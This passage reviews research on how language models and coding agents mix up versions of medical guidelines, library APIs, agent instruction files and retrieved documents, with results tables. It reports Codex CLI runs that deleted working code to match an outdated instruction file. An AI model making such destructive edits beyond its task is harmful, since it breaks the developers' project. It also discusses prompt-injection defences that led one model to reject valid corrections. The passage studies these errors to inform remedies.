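A model may know that a guideline has changed and still leave out part of the change. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, studied this with 1,709 revised recommendations. Their design has three conditions:

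| What the model receives | What can influence its answer |
|---|---|
| No guideline text | What it learned in training |
| The old recommendation only | Its training and the old text |
| The old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline | Its training, the old text and the new evidence |

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the influence of an outdated document. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the new evidence, since the model has the old recommendation in both. The main results use only the third condition, where an outdated detail could come from either the supplied text or the model's weights.

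In that condition, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reflected the change in 91% of its answers. Its recommendation was clinically correct in 80%, but it included everything important about the revision in only 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models tested, scored 98%, 92% and 78% on the same measures. Similarly, a chatbot that answers "14 days" without adding that the period starts at delivery would reflect the change, but the customer could still count from the wrong day.

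Qwen3-4B fell short in 41% of its answers, mostly for reasons other than version confusion. It kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers and mixed old and new guidance in 4.5%. Common errors included leaving out a condition, giving the wrong strength of recommendation, and applying a recommendation to the wrong group of patients.

Outdated content remained in 10.7% of answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% when the new guideline had added a recommendation. The difference remained after Zeng and colleagues adjusted for the length and similarity of the texts, among other factors. The figure for additions may be lower because there was little old guidance to repeat.

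They also told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over conflicting older guidance. This reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and mixed answers from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinical correctness rose from 80% to 83%. But the share of complete answers hardly changed.

GPT-5 extracted the revisions from the guidelines, checked them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect every stage. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and found a similar pattern, with 92% reflecting the change and 52% including all of it. Of the 144 answers they judged incomplete, 61 were clinically wrong and the other 83 were consistent with the updated guidance.

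### Tests with questions about both versions

A test can show which way a model errs only if the older version governs some of its questions and the newer version governs others. The same model must also answer both kinds:

| Test | Older version governs some questions | Newer version governs some questions | Same models answer both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, German statutes | Yes | Yes | No |
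| Huang and colleagues, Chinese judgments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, naming the version in force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sobhani and colleagues, Bangladeshi customs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guan and colleagues, medical guidelines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues, revised recommendations | No | Yes | No |

The strongest evidence for later-version errors comes from the Chinese judgments, because Huang and colleagues counted errors in both directions. Accuracy on the medical questions was much lower for older guidelines, which also suggests a preference for newer guidance. But on questions about current guidelines, most of GPT-5's wrong choices were outdated recommendations. A model can therefore make both kinds of error, and developers who only push it toward newer material may worsen its answers about older cases.

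Overall accuracy also depends on how many questions of each kind a test contains. A model that scores 82% on new-law cases and 1% on old-law cases averages about 42% on an equal mix. If only one case in ten fell under the older law, the same model would average 74%. A law firm would need to know the mix of its own cases before using either average.

None of these tests can fully distinguish a model that doesn't know a version from one that confuses it with another. Huang and colleagues come closest with their direct questions, but these covered a fixed set of provisions rather than the ones a model got wrong in a particular case. To tell the two problems apart, a tester would have to ask about both versions by name after each wrong answer. In the auditor case, a model that correctly gives both caps and their dates but still awards 1.2 million euros knows both versions but has failed to apply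 that knowledge.

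## Library versions and outdated instructions in coding

Software libraries are collections of ready-made code that other programs use, and they too exist in many nearly identical versions. A new release may rename a single argument and leave most functions unchanged. In seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, the argument `bw` once controlled the smoothing of a violin plot. By version 0.13.0, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` had replaced it. When researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for such a plot in version 0.13.0, it wrote `bw=1.5`, and the code failed their test.

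This outdated-version error comes from *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), a set of programming problems about library versions. A reader could easily miss the error, but if the code calls a function that a release has removed, the program stops when run and shows an error message that points to the faulty line. A wrong refund period, by contrast, may go unnoticed until the shop refuses a customer's refund.

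Running the code reveals only errors that break something or that a test checks for. Library developers often keep a deprecated argument working for a while, so code that uses it may still run. The seaborn test caught `bw` because it included a check for that argument.

### Writing code for a named version

Misra and colleagues wrote 328 problems about documented changes in 26 Python libraries. Each problem names a version, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version installed. Most of the versions came out between 2021 and 2023, so most of the tested models' training data probably covered them. The researchers designed the problems to test whether a model can choose between versions covered in its training data, which is the core of version confusion.

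The best models solved 48% to 51% of the problems. They date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to today's models, but they do allow a comparison of different kinds of help:

| Help given | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the version number | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 47.9% | 45.1% | 49.4% |
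| Passages from the library's documentation | 58.5% | 56.1% | 56.7% |
| The error from one test and a second attempt | 63.4% | 65.9% | 61.3% |

Running a test helped most, but part of the gain did not carry over to the hidden tests. GPT-4.1 initially passed the visible and hidden tests at about the same rate. After seeing the error, it passed 77% of the visible tests and 63% of the hidden ones. An error message like the one in the seaborn example, which named the two new arguments, also reveals the answer.

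The gain from documentation is probably an underestimate, because the search found only about half of the relevant documents. Web search was less useful. GPT-4o solved 24% of the problems as an agent with a web search tool, 33% when the agent could also run its code, and 49% when it answered directly.

A failed test doesn't prove that a model confused two versions, since it may have made an ordinary programming mistake. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, offer a better comparison. They took 316 tasks and ran each model's code once with older library releases and once with newer ones:

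| What the model received | GPT-OSS-120B, older | GPT-OSS-120B, newer | Kimi K2.5, older | Kimi K2.5, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 27% | 37% | 32% | 41% |
| Library names and version numbers | 29% | 36% | 35% | 44% |
| Documentation for the version | 31% | 38% | 36% | 40% |
| Source code of the installed library | 33% | 39% | 38% | 46% |

The models did worse with older releases in every condition. When they received only the task, with no indication of which release was installed, their code fitted the newer release more often. This looks like the preference for current law in the Chinese court cases. But older libraries may also be harder to use, for example because they lack a convenient function.

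Many projects pin their dependencies by listing the exact version of each library in a file. A model can learn from this file which version applies, but the second row suggests that knowing the version isn't enough. Telling the models the version number narrowed the gap in scores between older and newer releases by about three points for GPT-OSS and by less than one for Kimi. Giving them the library's source code worked better, though it added only two to four points to the scores on older releases.

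Of the 737 failures without any help, 413 were programs that ran but gave a wrong result. With the source code provided, the total fell to 676, but 420 of those were wrong results. Most failures therefore came from either ordinary mistakes or changes in library behavior that cause no error message.

An example from Le-Anh and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell a version error from an invention. A model called a function in w3lib, a library for processing web pages, with an argument named `base_url`. The program crashed because the installed version uses the name `baseurl`. When given the library's source code, the model wrote the right name. They call this a version-specific argument, but their example doesn't identify any release that accepted `base_url`. The model may have guessed a plausible name.

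### Code that works but is out of date

Because deprecated functions often still run, the score on a test depends on whether it accepts them. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, scored the same programs both ways. Their lenient score accepts any program that passes the tests, and their strict score also requires it to avoid deprecated functions. They used 82 tasks in which a model had to write new code and 82 in which it had to adapt working code to different library versions. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024:

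| Task | Lenient score | Strict score | Working programs with deprecated functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new code | 25 of 82 | 18 of 82 | 7 of 25 |
| Adapting existing code | 53 of 82 | 35 of 82 | 18 of 53 |

About three in ten of the programs that passed their tests used deprecated functions, which the library's developers wanted to retire. The researchers chose these tasks because they involve such functions, so the share would be lower in ordinary work.

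Some attempts to improve the model mostly added more code of this kind. Wu and colleagues trained adapters that each specialize in certain library versions, and a component that selects among them. On the adaptation tasks, the number of working programs rose from 53 to 66, but only six of the 13 additional programs passed the strict test.

The adapters also created a new source of version confusion, because they help only if the selecting component reliably picks the right one. In one case, it chose an adapter trained on version 1.1.3 of the `datasets` library when the task required version 1.12.0. The resulting code used arguments that the newer version didn't accept.

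The strict score matters for a project that upgrades regularly, because the next release may remove a deprecated function. It may not be the better measure for a project that will stay on its installed version, because the function is a legitimate part of that version and replacing it may bring no benefit.

### New documentation against old habits

When a library changes after a model's training, developers often paste the new documentation into the prompt. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 270 changes in Python libraries, all released after December 2023. The 11 models, GPT-4o mini and ten open models with up to 34 billion parameters, had finished training before then and are all weak by current standards.

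Each model had to write a short program demonstrating a changed function. The researchers first checked whether the program made any attempt to use the update, and then ran the programs that did:

| What the model received | Attempted to use the update | Of those, ran successfully |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the change | 75% | 43% |
| The description and the documentation | 93% | 66% |
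| Both, with instructions to reason and then check the code | 95% | about 74% |

Models had the most trouble when a function kept its name but changed in a detail such as an argument. Even with the documentation, they tried to use 87% of these updates, and only 58% of those programs ran. For functions with a recommended replacement, the figures were 95% and 77%. Like the change from 30 to 14 days, a changed argument leaves nearly everything around it the same. Ashik and colleagues suggest that such small changes conflict more strongly with what the model has learned. Checking the finished code against the documentation helped particularly with these changes, raising the share that ran from 58% to 68%.

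Models rarely used only the old function. With all the help in the last row, 195 of the roughly 2,970 programs failed to use the update. Of these, 32 used only the old function and 24 mixed it with the new one, together about 2% of all programs. Another 82 ignored the requested change, and some of those probably followed an older version too.

NumPy 2.0.0 introduced the function `unique_values`. When given the new function's documentation, GPT-4o mini called the older function `unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. Someone skimming the program would see the new name even though the model had not called the new function.

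The 2% may understate the influence of old versions. Wrong arguments caused 27% of the failures among programs that tried to use the update but didn't run. The study doesn't separate arguments that were right in an earlier version from arguments that never existed. A tester could do so by running each failed program with the older release installed. If the program works there, the model probably wrote it for the wrong version.

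### Versions chosen from memory

A model starting a new project has to choose library versions as well as use them. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. The models had to write code and, in one of two formats, note a version number beside every library they imported. They had no tools for looking up releases.

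The models chose old versions. The median release date of the versions each model named was earlier than its training cutoff by 9 months for Kimi K2.5, 16 months for GPT-5.4 and 31 months for Qwen3.5-397B. The Kimi and Qwen figures are uncertain because the researchers got those two cutoffs, but not GPT-5.4's, by asking the models, which is unreliable.

The models also often chose the same version. Of all the version numbers they gave for `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, 75% were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. Wang and colleagues suggest that a version accumulates mentions in documentation and project files for years after its release, so the training data contains many more mentions of older versions than of recent ones. This fits the audits that found old copies of Wikipedia pages in new web data.

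Old versions can have security flaws that later releases fix. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks involved at least one library version with a known vulnerability. But the researchers filled in the latest release wherever a model gave no version and counted that release's flaws too, so the figures partly reflect flaws in the newest releases. This probably explains why Django 6.0.1, a very recent release, tops their list of vulnerable versions.

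Many of the chosen versions also failed to install. Under Python 3.12, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20% of the tests on a second set of tasks, mostly because installation failed before any test could run. The same choices worked much better with an older Python. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed a check of whether the libraries installed and the code used them correctly 91% of the time under Python 3.10 and 34% under Python 3.12. The model had apparently recalled versions that worked together a few years ago. Each model produced between 84 and 249 sets whose versions conflicted with each other during installation. These sets are similar to blended answers, since each version may be real but the combination doesn't work.

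About 11% of the version numbers didn't match any published release. Some of these are closer to imprecise recall than invention. For example, several models gave version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, an image-processing library whose releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

Telling GPT-5.4 to avoid vulnerable versions reduced the share of its tasks with a vulnerability only from 46% to 44%, while giving it a suitable version number for each library reduced the share to 11%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplying the versions also raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 7% to 46%. GPT-5.4's pass rate did not improve, since the versions it chose on its own already installed in most cases.

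Agents can look up version numbers themselves. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested this with two agents: Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in a similar program called OpenCode. Both programs let a model edit files and run commands on a computer. The agents carried out 60 tasks three times each, and the tasks didn't mention libraries or versions. The researchers counted a version as stale if the project file excluded the latest release:

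| Where the software comes from | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated jobs for code projects) | 30 of 30 stale | 30 of 30 stale |
| Maven (mainly Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

The overall rates were 29% for Opus and 39% for DeepSeek, but they depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Without GitHub Actions, they would be 10% and 22%.

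The agents did well where a standard command finds the latest release and records it in the project file. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote version tags from memory, such as version 4 of an action that had reached version 7. Looking up the version also mattered for Maven, where Opus consulted the online catalog in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in only 14.

Neither agent's Python projects excluded the latest release, whereas the models in Wang and colleagues' study, which had no tools, named versions that were often years old. The studies used different models and tasks, but the agents' ability to look up versions probably explains much of the difference.

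A model can look up a library's version and still end up with the wrong one. DeepSeek twice searched a Maven index that was out of date. In another run, it found the latest release of a database library, 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

Sharma and colleagues built a program, also called YUL, that checks every version an agent tries to record. If the version isn't the latest, YUL blocks the change and supplies the current number. With YUL, 39 of 42 stale Opus runs and 52 of 54 stale DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release.

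But the latest release isn't always the right one. Both agents sometimes chose an older version because newer ones didn't work with the software on the computer. For example, one task required code that would run on Java 7, and the agents usually picked an old release of the programming language Kotlin that still supported it. In such cases, a tool that requires the newest version makes later-version errors more likely. It would be safer to require the newest release that works with the rest of the project, and to run the project's tests before accepting it.

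### Instruction files that no longer match the code

Projects also contain written instructions for agents. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, reads one called AGENTS.md. Developers use these files to record how they build the project and which conventions the code follows. If they later change a convention in the code but not in the file, the agent receives both versions.

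*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites two surveys that suggest outdated instruction files are common. In 441 company projects, developers had never changed 74% of the instruction files after adding them. An automatic check of 356 public projects found that 23% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. The first figure alone is weak evidence, since an unchanged file may still be correct.

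To measure the effect on agents, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. In each, the code consistently followed one set of conventions and the instruction file called for another. For example, the code might record progress messages with Python's logging system while the file told agents to use `print`. The agents had to add a feature that required four or five choices between such conventions. Across the projects, each convention appeared sometimes in the file and sometimes in the code, so an agent's general preference for one convention couldn't explain the results.

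Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every task four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever the documentation contradicted it, and to list every such conflict when it finished.

The 320 runs gave these results:

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
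|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90% of all choices followed the outdated CLAUDE.md file. Claude Code nearly always noticed that the file conflicted with the existing code, but still gave priority to the file. In one reply, it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault.

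In 20 runs, Codex CLI went further and changed working code to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. When the researchers restored the project's original tests, 17 of the 20 failed them.

The tests missed most of the other errors, however. Without the added sentence, Claude Code passed every test even though 86% of its choices followed the outdated file. Tests are good at catching version errors that break a program, but they often miss ones that only make it inconsistent, such as a new module that uses `print` in a project that otherwise uses logging.

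Inconsistency can also do harm. Xu and Wu describe an earlier experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which the code stored money as whole cents, but an outdated rule called for decimal numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. The agents followed the rule. In Xu and Wu's own experiment, Claude Code followed the instruction file in fewer than half of its choices about money. Agents may have become more careful with such rules, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

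Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behavior to how each text reaches the model. The instruction file arrives in the prompt as an instruction, while the code arrives later as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. Models give the same priority to an outdated line in the instruction file.

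In the YUL experiment, OpenCode passed YUL's corrections to DeepSeek as tool output, and DeepSeek flagged them as a possible attack in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs. In one run it rejected version 7 of an action as nonexistent. Opus never flagged the corrections this way, and Claude Code instructs the model to treat such messages as coming from the user. A model may therefore not accept a correct and current version number if it arrives through a channel the model has learned to distrust.

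The added sentence tells the agent exactly what to do in this situation, so it would work under most other explanations too, and its success doesn't prove this one. A more direct test would supply the same outdated conventions once as an instruction file and once as an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool. If agents followed the conventions much less often in the second case, the difference would have to come from how they were supplied.

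The sentence is a practical fix. Runs with it took slightly less time and used slightly fewer tool calls than runs without it, and nobody had to find the outdated lines first.

### When the file describes a planned change

In all 40 projects, the researchers had decided that the instruction file was outdated, but in real projects the existing code can be the outdated side. Suppose a team decides to replace `print` with logging and starts by adding "Use logging for progress messages" to the instruction file. The existing code still uses `print` everywhere. An agent that gives priority to existing code, the rule that worked so well in the experiment, would follow the outdated version and write more `print` statements, which the team would also have to convert.

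The agent can't distinguish the two situations using only the file and the code, because both situations involve the same kind of disagreement. It needs to know whether the file or the code changed last and what the team intended. Most projects keep a history of when each line changed, which the agent could consult. If the team added the line about logging last week and last touched the `print` statements two years ago, the file probably describes a plan. The dates are only a clue, since someone may copy an old instruction into a new file. Xu and Wu didn't test planned changes or give the agents a task that depended on the project's history.

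They also suggest that developers train models to separate rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and an agent should follow it whatever the code looks like. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so an agent can check it against the code. A planned change falls between the two, because it concerns code that doesn't exist yet. An agent that checked it against the current code would wrongly conclude it was out of date.

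Teams can avoid much of this by writing down which code a convention covers, just as version 4 of the refund policy covers purchases from 1 March onwards. With a line such as "New modules use logging; older modules use print until we convert them", the agent has little to guess. Without one, the second half of the added sentence becomes important, because an agent that reports each conflict gives the team a chance to correct the agent when it has chosen wrongly.

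## Retrieving the right version of a document

A coding agent loads its instruction file automatically, but a shop's chatbot usually depends on a search program to find the right policy. If the search returns only version 3 for a March purchase, the model will give the wrong deadline even if it reads that version correctly.

### Why search by meaning fails on versions

Most of these search programs compare texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. It does the same with the question. The program then scores each passage by the angle between the two vectors:

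similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's vector. The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the vectors' lengths. The highest possible score is 1.

Suppose each vector had only three numbers, measuring how much a text concerns refunds, deadlines and delivery. "How long do I have to return this?" might get (3, 3, 0), the rule in version 3 (3, 2, 0) and the rule in version 4 (3, 2, 1). The scores are then 0.98 for version 3 and 0.94 for version 4. Version 3 comes first because version 4 mentions delivery and the question doesn't. The numbers in real vectors don't have such clear meanings, but the scores still depend on the text and not on which version is in force.

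Splitting documents into passages makes the right version harder to find. The ordinary search that Huwiler and colleagues tested used passages of 512 tokens. In a long policy, the refund rule may end up in a different passage from the heading that gives the version number, so the program compares a passage that doesn't contain that number.

Search by meaning can also miss a replacement document whose text is too different from the question. Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The best match is the original warning, which describes the flaw and says that no fix exists. Two months later, the developers published a release note saying that version 4.17.12 fixed it. The note answers the question but ranks 420th of 2,300 documents because it is about a release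 and hardly mentions the flaw.

### Following the link to the newer document

Bacellar proposes a measure called temporal compliance accuracy. A search result passes if it leads to the correct answer and if every replaced document in it appears with a document that replaced it. For the lodash question, a result with only the warning fails. A result with both the warning and the release note passes, although a model could still use the wrong one. The measure assumes that the newest document is the one that applies, so it can't detect later-version errors.

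Ordinary search did badly on this measure in three collections of real documents. The alternative was a two-stage search, which first finds the old document and then follows a stored link to its replacement. The table shows how often the controlling document was among the first five results:

| Documents | Matching words | Search by meaning | Two-stage search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 security warnings and release notes | 13.8% | 27.0% | 97.5% |
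| 122 US Supreme Court decisions and the decisions that overruled them | 89.3% | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| 500 drug labels and recall notices | 0.4% | 6.4% | 77.4% |

Matching words worked well for court decisions because a court that overrules a case names it. Larger embedding models didn't help with the security documents. In one family, the success rate fell from 26% to 21% as the models grew tenfold.

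The two-stage figures mostly measure how easily a search finds the old document. Bacellar built the tests from known pairs, so the second stage had a correct link to follow. The drug results are also debatable, because a recall of contaminated lots usually leaves the drug's approval in force. In the security tests, 2,000 of the roughly 2,300 documents were artificial warnings, which affects how low a release note ranks.

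Bacellar also splits the chance of success into three factors:

success = P(finding the old document) × P(choosing the right chain of versions) × P(finding the controlling document in that chain)

The middle factor matters when several chains look alike. If a shop has separate refund policies for two countries and the system can't tell which one applies, that factor can drop to 1/2. The system then succeeds less than half the time, even if the other two factors are 0.95 and 1.

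### An outdated passage beside the current one

When a search returns both versions of a document, the model has to choose between them. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this, using facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia in 2024. Each model received a passage with the current answer and a second passage that was either irrelevant or an outdated version of the first. The prompt gave today's date and the date of each passage, and told the model to prefer the most current information.

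| Model | Second passage irrelevant | Second passage outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% right, 4% wrong | 83% right, 10% wrong |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% right, 5% wrong | 68% right, 17% wrong |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% right, 4% wrong | 56% right, 22% wrong |

When the search found only the outdated passage, models gave more wrong answers than when it found nothing relevant. In the remaining cases, the models said they didn't know. The comparison isolates the harm from an outdated passage, though these models are from 2024 and current ones may well do better.

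The order of the passages also affected accuracy, in opposite directions for different models. Llama 3.1 70B got 90% right with the newer passage first and 75% with the older one first. Qwen got 42% right with the newer passage first and 70% with the older one first. A shop that always puts the newest policy at the top could therefore raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

Favoring recent pages in the search only partly solves the problem. Before Ouyang and colleagues lowered the scores of older pages, the first five results included the current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Afterward, the share with an outdated document fell to 50%, but the share with the current one also fell, to 70%. A page that hasn't changed for years may still be current, and a search that favors recent pages will rank it lower.

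Ouyang and colleagues consider the close similarity between their outdated and current passages a limitation, because outdated information on the web is more varied. But this similarity makes the test more relevant to version confusion.

### A graph of versions and changes

Huwiler and colleagues built VersionRAG, a search system that stores the relations between versions in a graph, a network of linked records. The graph connects each document to its versions in order, and each version to its passages. It also stores the changes between versions, which VersionRAG takes from published lists of changes or finds by comparing consecutive versions.

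A language model first classifies each question as being about a document's content, its list of versions or a change between versions. If the question names a version, the system searches only that version's passages.

VersionRAG correctly answered 90% of 100 questions about 34 software documents. Ordinary search answered 58% correctly, and GraphRAG, which links the things that documents mention but doesn't model versions, answered 64%. The most relevant questions here are the 20 about the content of a named version, of which VersionRAG got all 20 right and ordinary search got 11. On ten questions about changes that weren't recorded in any list, VersionRAG got six right and the other systems got at most one.

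Huwiler and colleagues designed the questions and VersionRAG around the same three types, so the questions suit the system. The results also depended on the model. With Llama 3 8B, which put only 76% of questions in the right category, VersionRAG scored 55% and ordinary search 47%.

VersionRAG can't convert a calendar date into a version. A shop would need to add that step, because customers know when they bought a lamp but not which version of the policy covers it.

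### Rewriting old entries

Another approach corrects the stored information whenever a new document arrives. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, describe a system called ERASE that stores short facts along with the dates when it learned that they were true or false. It handles a new document in three steps:

1. It finds the stored facts most similar to the document.
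2. A language model decides whether the document supports each fact, contradicts it or doesn't affect it. ERASE marks a contradicted fact as false from that date or rewrites it. For example, news that Mary has lost her warehouse job makes "Mary works in a warehouse" false.
3. It adds the new facts from the document.

On questions about news and simple conversations, ERASE raised accuracy over ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 points with one model and 6 to 10 with another. It brought no clear gain when the system had to infer a change, such as Jane no longer being Bob's coworker after Bob mentions a new job.

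ERASE's first step relies on similarity, so it could miss an old entry that looks very different from the document that replaces it. For policies, marking an old rule as false from 1 March is safer than rewriting it, because the rule stays available for earlier purchases.

### Version history as database fields

*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepKnown, a commercial system that answers questions about Chinese government rules, such as who qualifies for a subsidy. DeepKnown stores each document's version history and scope in a database. When a document arrives, a model extracts its issuer, dates, region, the people it covers and the documents it replaces, and human reviewers check the results. DeepKnown uses these fields to exclude documents that don't apply before it ranks the rest.

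It would be cheaper to add a note to the text, such as "issued in 2019, replaced in 2023". Wang and colleagues give three reasons for preferring fields:

- The model that writes the answer would have to trust the note over a passage that matches the question more closely. Earlier studies suggest that models do this less reliably when the context is long or contains distracting text.
- A system learns that a document has been replaced only after it has stored that document. With notes, it would have to edit the old passages and compute their vectors again. With fields, it only has to update one link.
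- A short note describes partial replacement poorly, for example when a new rule replaces only one article of an old one.

Filtering by fields has its own risk, because a wrong date can remove the right document from the search. DeepKnown therefore excludes documents only when its confidence in the extracted information is high, and otherwise ranks them lower. If it finds too little evidence, it loosens the filters one at a time. If that fails, it returns no answer and lists the missing information.

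Wang and colleagues compared DeepKnown with Google's Gemini File Search, a service that searches uploaded documents, on 200 questions and about 73,000 documents. An AI judge scored each answer by the share of expected points it contained. DeepKnown averaged 97.7 out of 100 and the Google service 88.1, a difference of 9.6 (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 13.8).

This is weak evidence that the fields themselves helped. The company behind DeepKnown ran the comparison, and the two systems used different language models and indexes. The Google service also returned nothing for six questions and gave no citation for two others. All eight scored zero under the scoring rules, which could account for up to 4 of the 9.6 points. In seven more cases, the service gave a wrong answer with citations, such as an allowance of 80,000 yuan instead of 200,000, but Wang and colleagues didn't trace these errors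 to outdated versions. The German statute questions are a more direct test, and models did better on them with provisions filtered by date than with web search.

### Policies that a memory system has marked invalid

Marking a policy as invalid helps only if the search uses that mark. Some AI agents have a memory system that stores facts and policies between sessions, and many of these systems keep old policies but mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five of these systems keep agents from acting on invalid policies.

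None did so in every case. Some failed to record the change when they had to recognize it from ordinary text. One recorded it but didn't pass the mark on to the application. Two returned the invalid policy despite the mark, one of them only after the researchers changed a default setting.

With those last two systems, agents did what the old policy allowed and the new one prohibited in 43% of trials. The agents saw the text of both policies but no dates or marks showing which had been replaced, so they had little basis for choosing. Telling them to disregard replaced policies reduced the rate only to 37%. The rate fell to zero when a filter removed the marked policies before the agents saw them.

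Instead of removing every replaced policy, a shop's filter should compare the purchase date with the period that each version covers.

### A second model that checks the source

A shop could also have a second model, often called a judge, check each answer before the customer sees it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges detect that an answer cites a replaced document. The test used 48 cases in which one internet standard had replaced another. The researchers gave each judge a dated question, an answer citing one of the standards, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both. They first removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement.

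Some answers wrongly cited a replaced standard. Others were correct but looked suspicious, such as those citing an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A judge got credit for catching an error only if it said the cited standard had been replaced.

When the judges also received a correct record of which standards were still in force, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. A simple lookup in the record would have done the same. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught, and how many false alarms it raised on 48 correct citations of updated standards:

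| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 caught, 8 false alarms | 9 caught, 0 false alarms | 23 caught, 8 false alarms |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 caught, 6 false alarms | 1 caught, 0 false alarms | 22 caught, 6 false alarms |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 caught, 9 false alarms | 9 caught, 4 false alarms | 17 caught, 7 false alarms |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 caught, 6 false alarms | 0 caught, 0 false alarms | 5 caught, 1 false alarm |

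The judges could have recognized many of the replacements from the texts, but with the incomplete record they usually approved the answer without comment. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't make them catch the replacements again. When warned that the record might omit replacements, three of the judges did catch them again, but most of their false alarms returned too. The warning seems to have made them rely on the texts again, without making them better at telling a replacement from an update.

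The judges also seemed to treat similarity as a sign that one document had replaced another. When they had no record, every update they wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the older standard. When a real replacement had a different title, Claude caught 7 of 15 and Gemma caught 2 of 15. A judge might therefore notice that version 4 of a refund policy replaces version 3, but miss a contract amendment that looks nothing like the original contract.

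A judge can score well by giving the same verdict regardless of the date, like the clerk who always said "current". In an earlier trial, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 errors, but it also objected to 43 of 48 answers that correctly cited the old standard for a date before its replacement. The four judges in the table made this mistake at most three times when they had no record.

### Errors that better retrieval leaves in place

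All of these systems depend on a person or program recording which version replaced which. OSV.dev, a public database of software flaws, contained only 23 of the 159 flaws in Bacellar's test. A wrong record can do as much harm as a missing one. If the shop enters 1 May instead of 1 March as the start date for version 4, a filter will remove the correct policy from the search results for every question about a March purchase. The shop can reduce this risk by recording a policy's start date and the version it replaces when it publishes the policy, so that no model has to extract them later.

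A search also can't choose between versions if the question gives no date. DeepKnown is supposed to ask for missing details, but all 200 test questions were answerable from the documents, so its score is weak evidence of how well it does this. The shop could look up the customer's order or ask for the purchase date. If neither is possible, the chatbot can give both rules and say which purchases each one covers.

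A model may have the right page and still give the wrong answer. Bacellar had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answer the security questions using the retrieved documents. With search by meaning, 39% of its answers wrongly described the flaw as unpatched. The two-stage search reduced this to 16%, or 26 of 159 answers. That search missed the release note in four cases, so the model had the note for at least 22 of the 26 wrong answers.

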